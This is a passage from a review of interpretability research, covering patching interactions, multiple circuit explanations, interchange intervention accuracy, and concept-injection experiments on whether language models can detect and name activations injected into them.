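With more components, more interactions can stay hidden from single patches. A formula with terms up to the third power has 10 coefficients for two components and 56 for five. If the connections between components are linear, single patches supply only 7 independent constraints in the first case and 16 in the second. Connections in real networks are not exactly linear, and an interaction of this kind had some effect on single-patch results in all 185 recorded runs from three models. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted from the connection had a mean-square effect more than ten times as large when they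 patched both components.

They then applied the four-run test to the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. In that circuit, earlier heads steer the name-copying heads' attention away from the repeated name. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered a name-copying head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. That figure averages over many combinations of values, and the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%.

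A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits that Kadu and colleagues had preregistered. One limit was 1% of the full range of the head's effect, which is looser than it sounds because it was about 6.5% of the typical effect in the original runs. A planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive, so Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

The near-zero result supports reusing measurements from this circuit, but it covers only part of the mechanism. Kadu and colleagues set the name-copying head's output themselves, so they tested only whether the two heads' contributions add up at the end of the network. They did not test how the earlier head changes the name-copying head's output, which is the earlier head's main role in the published circuit.

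### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check for each input whether it alone is 1.

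Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 535.8 ways, consistent with the activations, to interpret each of these sub-networks' neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's internal variables when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

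As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

The 85 circuits are less troubling because Méloux and colleagues selected them only for being sufficient. A circuit that can compute XOR alone may contribute little when the whole network is running. The necessity test that Cheng and colleagues used would reject any circuit whose removal left the behaviour intact. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed a causal test.

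Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations, and Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. But explanations that fit every intervention so far may predict different results for the next one, like the two mechanisms for heads A and B. Researchers with rival explanations should look for an intervention that would separate them. It isn't known how many explanations would fit a large language model. Training the small networks on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope that fewer would fit models that have to do many things with the same components.

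### Scoring a mechanism that fits only part of the time

The swapping test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Researchers write the proposed mechanism as an algorithm and match each of its variables to part of the network. They then run the network on one input while setting the matched part to the value it has on another input, and make the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm produce the same answer.

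Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example that one can check by hand. A network has to answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. In the proposed algorithm, h₁ stores the first input, h₂ stores the second, and the network checks that both are 1. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. The network agrees with the algorithm on 26 of them, or 81.25%.

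That score is weak evidence of a mostly correct mechanism. The algorithm's answer is "false" on 24 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. Of the eight swaps where the answer should be "true", the network agrees only on the two that replace a value with itself, and it fails on all six that change the value. For instance, if both inputs are 1 and h₁ takes its value from the input (1, 0), the sum is 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, which is not greater than 1.

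The failures are confined to sums of 0.95 or 1, and one small training step brought the agreement to 100%. The accuracy alone doesn't show how systematic or narrow the failures are. It also depends on the mix of swaps, so Asiaee treats that mix as part of the claim. Researchers should at least report separate results for the swaps where the algorithm predicts a changed answer. If most of the failures occur on those swaps, the network probably works differently from the algorithm.

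A score of about 80% can also come from an algorithm that is exactly right for only some inputs. Suppose it describes the network perfectly on 80% of inputs and not at all on the rest. Both inputs in a random swap will come from the first group 64% of the time. If the other swaps agree half the time by chance, as they might with yes-or-no answers, the overall score is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82%. An algorithm that is slightly wrong everywhere could get the same score. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by restricting the swaps to the first group, where agreement should rise to 100% if the algorithm is exactly right for those inputs.

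Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a method. They trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate short logical expressions, then assigned different inputs to different algorithms. They gave any remaining inputs a trivial description, which specifies only that the network produces the right answer. They call the share of inputs with a non-trivial description the strength of the hypothesis. When they required perfect agreement, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs, while one pair covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% agreement, every candidate covered all the inputs even though the candidates described different computations, so in this experiment 80% agreement gave no reason to prefer one mechanism to another.

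Pîslar and colleagues chose each group of inputs because an algorithm worked on them, so good agreement within a group is partly a result of that selection. The evidence for a partial mechanism would be stronger if researchers could predict which inputs belong to the group, for example those that start with a negation, and then confirm the prediction on inputs they had not used.

The score also depends on how freely researchers may search for the matching parts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs if the match can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, flexible matches gave more than 80% agreement for a small network with random weights. Language models with random weights reached 100% on the task of completing a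 sentence with the right name, although they couldn't do the task at all.

When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear matches, agreement in a 410-million-parameter language model was nearly perfect only after full training. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a good control, as scrambled labels are for a steering vector. If the same search finds 80% agreement in both the trained and untrained networks, the score is evidence that the search is powerful, and the trained network may not have the proposed mechanism.

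## Behavioural evidence: models that report injected concepts

Language models are trained on human writing about inner life, so a convincing answer to "What are you thinking?" is weak evidence about a model's internal states. Concept injection lets researchers check the answer against the concept they added. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to test several Claude models made by Anthropic, where Lindsey works. The results first appeared in October 2025, and most later experiments have used the same design.

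Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words by subtracting the average activation for other words from the activation for that word. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector at the layer it came from, starting at the line before that question and continuing to the end of the reply.

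To count as introspective awareness, a report has to meet four conditions:

- The description of the internal state is accurate.
- The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- The influence runs inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written.
- The network represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it, instead of turning the state directly into words.

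Suppose researchers add a vector for love, ask a model what it is thinking about, and get the reply "I am thinking about love". The reply is accurate and depends on the vector, but the vector may only have made "love" the most likely word to finish the sentence. Lindsey's question is harder to answer this way, because there is no obvious reason why a vector for love would make the word "yes" more likely. Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

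Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, answer yes, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes replies in which the model could have found the answer by reading its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network, with an injection strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well. Claude Opus 4 had a similar success rate, and the other models did worse. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so their true false-positive rates are probably below 3%.

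If each of the 50 concepts counts as one observation, the 20% rate is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%. Lindsey also picked the layer and strength that gave the highest rate. The effect still appeared when Lindsey tested other concepts at the same setting. Opus 4.1 had some successes in every category of word and did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The failures varied with injection strength. After weak injections, the model usually reported nothing. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even though the concept appeared in its answer, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". After strong injections, the concept dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The model failed to report some concepts even at strengths that were enough for others.

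Training also affected how reliable the reports were. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, often reported injections that had not happened, and none of them correctly reported real injections at a rate above its false-positive rate. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also had many false positives.

### Lindsey's controls

To test whether the vectors made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

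Random vectors had no effect at the sizes that worked for concepts. When Lindsey made them as large as a concept vector at a strength of 8, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain the 20% by itself, but a large enough disturbance can produce a report even if it represents nothing in particular. At a strength of 4, subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding it. The words the model then claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern.

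Another possible explanation is that the vector makes the model inclined to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept either way. The model still reported an injection in nine of 50 trials (18%). This is good evidence against the explanation, but the result is compatible with a true rate as low as 10%, so the inclination could account for some of the original effect.

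The reports depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, and only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. Because the model said "yes" 20% of the time without injection, the vector may be responsible for only about half of the "yes" answers given with it.

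### A task with a different best layer

In another experiment, Lindsey had the model read a sentence and give the word that came to mind, replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations before the replaced answer, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards, while asking the question, did not have a similar effect.

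According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, this worked best slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1 and had no effect at the layer that was best for reporting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that different mechanisms support the two behaviours. This is plausible because a single mechanism that reads the residual stream at one depth should give both tasks the same best layer. But Lindsey built each vector at the layer where it was added, so the best layers could also differ because vectors from different layers suit different tasks.

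### A general shift towards "yes"

A much smaller model failed Lindsey's control with unrelated questions. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked the model whether it had detected a thought. For comparison, they also asked it factual questions with the answer "no", such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Injecting at the first layer and the highest strength raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by about 0.01 on average.

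Without the control, the model would have seemed very good at the task, with a detection accuracy of 97.3% at that setting. But Hahami and colleagues counted any rise above the usual log-odds of −3.96 as a "yes". A rise of 3.19 leaves the log-odds at about −0.8, so on average the model still favoured "no".

The same shift might also explain the reports from Claude, because Lindsey's control counted answers, which can hide a shift in log-odds. If injection always adds 5 to the log-odds of "yes", a detection question that starts at −6 goes from almost no "yes" answers to 27%, while "Is the Earth flat?", starting at −15, reaches only about 0.005%.

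This criticism comes from *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that tested 14 open-weight models. Averaged over the models, injection shifted answers to the detection question no more than answers to factual questions. Individual models differed widely, however. Answers to the detection question shifted by about 4 more than answers to the factual ones in one small Qwen model, and by almost 3 less in a larger one. The post suggests that injection weakens any strong preference. In several models, injection also shifted answers towards "no" on questions where "yes" is obviously correct, such as whether the Earth is round. A simple bias towards "yes" could not cause this.

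Some larger open models respond more to the detection question. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Vogel (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model later used for the nine-concept experiment. When sampled normally, the model denied detecting an injection, but injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%. When the prompt also explained how a transformer could access its earlier states, the same injection raised the probability from 0.76% to 53%, or by about 5 in log-odds. On unrelated questions with the same explanation, it raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.001% to 0.005%, or by only about 1.6 in log-odds. The model began with a much stronger preference for "no" on those questions, so its answers to them should have shifted more if injection merely weakened strong preferences.

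Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar contrast in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They applied the logit lens to trials on which the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the probability ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers reduced it. On unrelated questions, injection lowered the ratio.

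Lederman and Mahowald also tried questions that resembled the original more closely, and the models did worse. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at layer 30, where it did distinguish the two at high injection strengths, it claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions in this format doesn't explain the whole effect, though it probably explains a good part of it.

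### Locating an injection

Hahami and colleagues also designed tasks in which answering "yes" does not improve the score. They injected a concept into one of ten numbered sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences and asked which was stronger, the model was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They moved the injection through all ten sentences and swapped the two strengths, so a preference for particular numbers could not produce these scores.

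*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) extended the tasks to six small models. The one-billion-parameter Llama model could not locate injections at first, but training on examples raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%.

These results establish that a model's answer can depend on where researchers altered its activations. They don't resolve the doubts about the yes-or-no reports. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at both tasks only when the injection was in the first few layers, whereas Claude's reports depended on injection at a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

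Locating an injection may also be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on OLMo 3 32B's activation at the last token of the prompt to identify which of nine sentences had been altered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Version of the model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | Not reported |
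| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

An injection leaves a trace at later tokens even in a network with random weights, because attention carries information forward. To answer correctly, a trained model needs only to connect this trace to a number, which requires no wider access to its own computations. The released model's accuracy also depended on the injection layer, falling to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

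The evidence conflicts on whether the injection has to represent a concept. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that three models could locate concept vectors more often than chance, but located random vectors of the same size less often than chance. However, half of Rubin and colleagues' injections were random, and an overall accuracy of 89.6% means that their model located at least 79% of those. Rubin and colleagues added vectors four times as long as a typical activation at the very start of the network, and a disturbance that large may be easy to find whatever its direction.

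### Noticing an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the two large models they tested can detect that something has happened to their activations without having any information about what it was. They used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, and excluded incoherent replies from their detection rates. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of trials and Llama on 31.7%, but neither named the right concept on more than about 14%. Neither model gave a false positive in its control trials, but 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama are too few to rule out true false-positive rates of several per cent.

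When the models named a wrong concept, it was rarely related to the injected one. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial information about the concept, one would expect injecting "ocean" to produce errors such as "river" more often than "apple".

How, then, do the models ever name the right concept? Lederman and Mahowald attribute this to ordinary steering. The vector is still active while the model writes its reply, so once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, the vector makes the right word more likely to follow. Three further experiments support this explanation:

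- Before the question, they made the model say the concept word, such as "Bread", where it would normally have said "Ok". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4.
- They stopped steering at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but from layer 50 onwards Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
- They recorded when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones took about 15 words at layer 20 and 43 at layer 35.

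The middle result has an exception for injections at layers 20 to 40, where stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept must have survived from the prompt, as it did in the nine-concept experiment. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may affect what the model writes without helping it detect the injection.

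The forum post reports a more direct test, which injected a concept and asked whether the model had detected a thought about a named concept. The named concept was sometimes the injected one and sometimes a different one, such as oceans when "masquerades" was injected. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the two concepts matched.

Lindsey considers it unsurprising that a steered model talks about the injected concept once it has reported an injection, but he thinks the initial "yes" needs explaining. He requires the report to come before the concept word. This doesn't separate detection from steering, because a model can genuinely detect an injection and then name the concept because of steering. The 20% for Claude may therefore include replies in which steering supplied the concept, so it is weak evidence that detection itself gave the model any information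 about the concept.

Many different injected vectors can produce the same "yes", so the answer does not identify which vector was injected. But some vectors produce it more easily than others. Concept vectors do so at sizes where random vectors have no effect, and vectors for abstract nouns do so more easily than those for other words.

### Noticing anything unusual

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would do as well as one that could detect interference with its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried to separate these abilities by adding a third kind of trial. On these trials, they left the activations alone and put a long list of instructions before the question, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention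 it in every response.

When the model could answer only "injection" or "no injection", these prompts often led it to report an injection. Gemma-3-27B did so on 48.5% of trials with the prompt, compared with 10.9% of trials with real injections and 0% of control trials. The restricted choice makes this result less damning, because the model could not say that the prompt was pushing it towards a concept, and "injection" was the closer of the two answers.

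Singh and colleagues therefore added the missing option. With one version of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushed the concept through the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model detected interference on 78% of the trials with an injection, but it attributed the interference to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. With another wording, it chose "injection" most of the time, regardless of what the researchers had done. Qwen-3-32B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

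Singh and colleagues conclude that these reports could come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular. The table only partly supports that conclusion. If the model responded equally to every irregularity, it should also have noticed the manipulated prompts, but it answered "nothing" on 55% of them. Those instructions were visible in the prompt, so a model that doesn't report them may have misunderstood the task, in which case its answers are also little evidence about its access to its activations. The successful injections were also at very early layers, such as layer 2 in Llama-3.1-70B, and Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

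Their broader argument doesn't depend on these numbers. A simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is unusually long would detect injections reliably without representing the network's own states. Accurate reports alone therefore can't show that a model meets Lindsey's fourth condition. Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed their three-way test might be relying on such a simple cue.

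Lindsey had also suggested an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism, so the two sides disagree mainly about what counts as "introspection". An anomaly detector would still be a mechanism by the definition used for networks, and the reports would still depend on it. If the objection is right and the mechanism only detects anomalies, the same parts are less likely to let a model report on its ordinary thoughts.

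### A replication with images

In November 2026, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models that accept both images and text (*Did I See It or Think It?*). On each trial the model saw an image and had to state in a fixed format what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. The best results came from Gemma-3-27B when it saw a plain grey image and the researchers injected a concept at layer 37 of 62.

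| Condition | Reports an injection | Names the exact concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept injected | 44.7% | 31.3% |
| No injection | 0.3% | – |
| Random vector of the same size | 0% | 0% |
| Concept injected, but the prompt asks only for the first word that comes to mind | – | 3.3% |

The experiment avoids some weaknesses of earlier ones. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose the layer and strength using 50 concepts, then tested 100 new ones. When near-synonyms counted as correct, the success rate was 38% on the original 50 and 33% on the new ones, so picking the best setting had inflated it only slightly. They measured the false-positive rate over 972 trials and used random vectors the same size as the concept vectors. Injection did not change the answer to any of 100 unrelated questions, although counting changed answers could miss a shift in log-odds.

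The rise from 3.3% to 31.3% is evidence, at least in this model, against the idea that steering alone supplies the concept. It is not conclusive, because the two prompts ask for different things. A vector might produce the concept more readily as "the injected thought" than as "the first word that comes to mind" for reasons unrelated to introspection. A useful further control would ask for a word in the same format but describe it as something other than the model's own thought.

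The other models were not as successful as Gemma at naming the injected concepts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61.3% of concept injections and 9.3% of random ones, and it reported no injection in any of the 151 control trials. But it named the exact concept only 3.3% of the time, which rose to 8.7% when it was asked for the first word that came to mind. Lederman and Mahowald would predict this pattern.

Gemma's own reports depended heavily on the image and the wording of the prompt. When the image showed an unrelated object, its success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%, again counting near-synonyms. Asking about the injection before asking about the image reduced the rate to zero, and so did an introduction adapted from Lindsey's. With another wording, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of images of objects when nothing had been injected. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture,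 such as "temptation" for an apple. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

An injected concept can still affect a model that fails to report it. When Gemma had to answer about the injection first, its success rate was zero. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised it to 38.7% by adding a second vector, built from the difference between trials that led towards "yes" and those that led towards "no". The second vector carried no information about the injected concept, so the right answers must have come from the original injection. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that an extra vector trained to improve such reports also helped with concepts left out of its training.

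### Which claims the reports support

The difference claim is secure for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma-3-27B. On the prompts tested, injecting a concept at suitable layers and strengths makes each of these models more likely to report an injected thought. The claim also holds for Llama-3.1-8B if the outcome is the log-odds of "yes", but in that model the injection affects answers to unrelated questions just as much.

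The evidence that injection affects the detection question more than other questions is good for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and for Qwen3-235B at some layers, because researchers compared probabilities as well as answers. Claude probably shows the same difference, but Lindsey's published figures can't exclude a general shift. Anthropic could settle this by comparing the log-odds of "yes" on the detection question and the control questions.

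The ordinary-cause claim is that when nobody is steering a model, the concepts active inside it cause its reports about what it is thinking. The experiments on injected thoughts don't test this, since they produce the reports by adding something absent in ordinary use. Gemma's false reports give some reason to doubt this claim, because an ordinary image led the model to describe its own associations as somebody else's interference.

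Lindsey's experiment with replaced answers comes closer. Without steering, models deny having intended words that were inserted into their answers. Injection changes that behaviour, so models may well normally use their earlier activations to judge whether a word was intended. To check, researchers could replace the injected vector with activations from a run in which the model was about to say "bread". If the model then said it had intended the word, the evidence would no longer depend on an artificial vector.

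Reports alone can't establish the carrier claim for any model, because an anomaly detector and a more elaborate monitor could produce the same answers. But the reports do limit what the carrier could be. In Claude, it has to respond to concept vectors at sizes where random vectors have no effect, and it has to influence the reply before the model has written anything about the concept. In Qwen3-235B, it has to work even if the vector disappears before the reply begins, and it seems to pass on very little about which concept the researchers injected.

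## Circuit evidence: what lies behind the reports

The reports alone don't show which parts of a model produce them. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues looked for those parts, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. They followed Lindsey's design, adding vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and running 100 trials for each. On average, the model reported an injection on 38% of these trials. When nothing was injected, it never reported an injection on prompts labelled "Trial 1" to "Trial 10", but on prompts labelled "Trial 30" it reliably reported a thought about apples.

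The average covers concepts with very different detection rates. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. An account of the mechanism therefore has to explain why the model detects some concepts and misses others.

### A default "no" and what weakens it

Macar and colleagues first replaced the output of one attention layer or one feed-forward part at a time with its average from runs without an injection. The feed-forward part of layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, and it was the only component whose output clearly raised detection when transplanted into a run without an injection.

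Macar and colleagues used transcoders to see what happens inside the feed-forward parts. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates a feed-forward part using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out the 200 features that pushed the answer hardest towards "no" and called them gates. The most important gate, in layer 45, is most active when nothing has been injected. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the vector.

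They then ran both kinds of mediation test. Restoring the gates to their undisturbed values, with the injection still in place, cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into an undisturbed one raised detection to at most 25.1%. Restoring the gates therefore removes about three quarters of the effect, and the gates alone can produce nearly two thirds of it. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" made almost no difference in either test. Gemma seems to report an injection mainly because its default "no" gets weaker, and hardly at all because something pushes it towards "yes".

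The gates act almost directly on the answer, so finding them doesn't explain how a disturbance weakens them. A single transcoder feature can't do this alone, because its response to a growing push goes in one direction only, while a gate has to fall for pushes in opposite directions. Two steps are enough, as a small example shows. Let x be how far the injection moves the activations along some direction. One feature outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and both output zero otherwise. The gate outputs 5 minus their sum, but never less than zero:

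gate = max(0, 5 − |x|)

The gate is at 5 with no injection. It falls to 2 when x is 3 or −3, and to 0 when x is 6 or −6. A gate like this would explain why subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding it in one of Lindsey's experiments on Claude.

Macar and colleagues found upstream features of this kind, which they called evidence carriers. They are most common in the layers just after the injection. Some respond to particular concepts, such as one for geological terms that becomes active when the researchers inject "granite". Others respond to many concepts, and several of these features are normally active around interjections in informal writing. Removing the carriers' response roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, while removing features with weak connections to the gate left its activity almost unchanged.

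Each carrier contributes very little. Macar and colleagues had to restore 441,000 features, about 7% of the transcoder features in the layers after the injection, to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Transplanting all of these carriers into undisturbed runs raised detection to only about 10.5%. The drop in detection is weaker evidence than the result for the gates, because restoring so many features undoes much of what the injection did to the network. The link from carriers to gates is better supported, because the researchers compared strongly and weakly connected features.

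Naming the concept depends much less on the gates. Macar and colleagues started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. The model then named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and restoring the gates lowered this only to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injection and identifying its content are largely separate.

### Why the model misses some concepts

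The circuit is also active on trials where the model reports nothing. Gemma never detected "monuments", yet removing the carriers during that injection still raised the gate's activity, so the carriers had been suppressing it. The gate usually stays more active for undetected concepts than for detected ones. In the example with x, a concept whose carriers responded half as strongly would leave the gate at 2 when x was 6. If the model answered "no" whenever the gate was above 1, it would miss that concept, even though the same mechanism had lowered the gate.

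This is probably only part of the explanation. The correlation between the main gate's activity and detection was just −0.23. Macar and colleagues did better when they used many features at once to predict each concept's detection rate:

| Basis of the prediction | Share of variance predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| Position along the direction that best separates the average detected and undetected concepts | 0.31 |
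| The whole concept vector | 0.44 |
| Activity of 4,500 transcoder features after the injection | 0.62 |

The rise from 0.44 to 0.62 suggests that later layers process the vector in ways that a linear formula doesn't capture. However, the features have an advantage because the researchers recorded them just before the answer, when some may only reflect the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give. Sampling noise explains little of the remaining variance, since with 100 trials the typical error in a concept's detection rate is at most 5 percentage points.

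A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by splitting each vector into its component along the separating direction and the remainder, then swapping one part at a time between detected and undetected concepts.

| Vectors | Original detection rate | After swapping the component along the direction | After swapping the rest |
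|---|---|---|---|
| Detected concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Undetected concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Swapping the rest changed the results, so the direction was not the only thing that mattered. They also subtracted one detected concept's vector from another's. In 23.3% of these pairs, the model reported an injection for both the difference and its exact opposite, whereas a single "yes" direction could produce a report for at most one of the two.

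The length of a vector was a poor predictor of whether Gemma would detect it, and the type of concept mattered more. Gemma was best at detecting concrete, distinctive things such as garlic and thunderstorms, and it never detected "irony" or "karma", whereas Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns. Even if both models have similar circuits, the strengths of the connections must differ.

### What training adds

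Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and about as often on trials with one. In this base version, replacing the output of any one layer made no real difference, and the main gate responded much less to injections. The transcoders came from the finished model and may fit the base version less well, but the layer replacements don't use transcoders and gave a consistent result.

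Macar and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B to find out which stage of training matters, because its developers have published versions from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, it was 11.5 percentage points less likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better reply in each pair, it was 9.8 points more likely.

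The comparison between replies seems to be the important part of DPO. When the researchers ran their own DPO on 5,000 pairs, the difference rose to 14.4 points. It was only 0.6 when they randomized which reply in each pair was labeled better, and −13.5 when they trained the model to imitate the better replies alone. Other changes to trained models also raised their detection rates considerably, so Gemma's 38% is not the most its existing parts can achieve.

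It isn't clear that DPO builds the gates, because the circuit was traced in Gemma but the training stages were compared in OLMo. With DPO applied to the base version of Gemma, the difference reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the finished model.

### Attention heads in three more models

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads. They studied Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, testing whether each model could locate an injected concept. They showed the model ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with that token's label or "none", and only the first token of its answer counted.

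An optimiser searched the middle layers for the 32 heads that together had the most influence on whether the model named any position. These gate heads make up 3% to 4% of each model's heads, and they are not the same as the gates in Gemma 3 27B, which are features of feed-forward parts. Zou and colleagues tested them on new concepts and new tokens by exchanging their outputs between runs with and without an injection. The figures show how often the model named a position, right or wrong:

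| Model | No injection | No injection, gate heads from an injected run | Injection | Injection, gate heads from an undisturbed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 41.8% | 62.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 69.3% | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 62.6% | 76.2% | 19.3% |

The optimiser ran separately for each direction of exchange, so the second and fourth columns come from different sets of heads, though about half the heads are in both. Random sets of heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

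One or two heads in a later layer, which Zou and colleagues call router heads, mainly affect which position the model names. In undisturbed runs, the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%. Replacing only the router heads' outputs in undisturbed runs hardly changed how often the models named a position at all. In injected runs, restoring only the router heads' undisturbed outputs lowered that rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, while restoring only the gate heads' lowered it by 35 to 57 points. When the gate heads had undisturbed outputs and the router heads had outputs from an injected run, the models still answered "none" on 54% to 76% of trials, so information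 about where an injection happened can be present without leading to a report.

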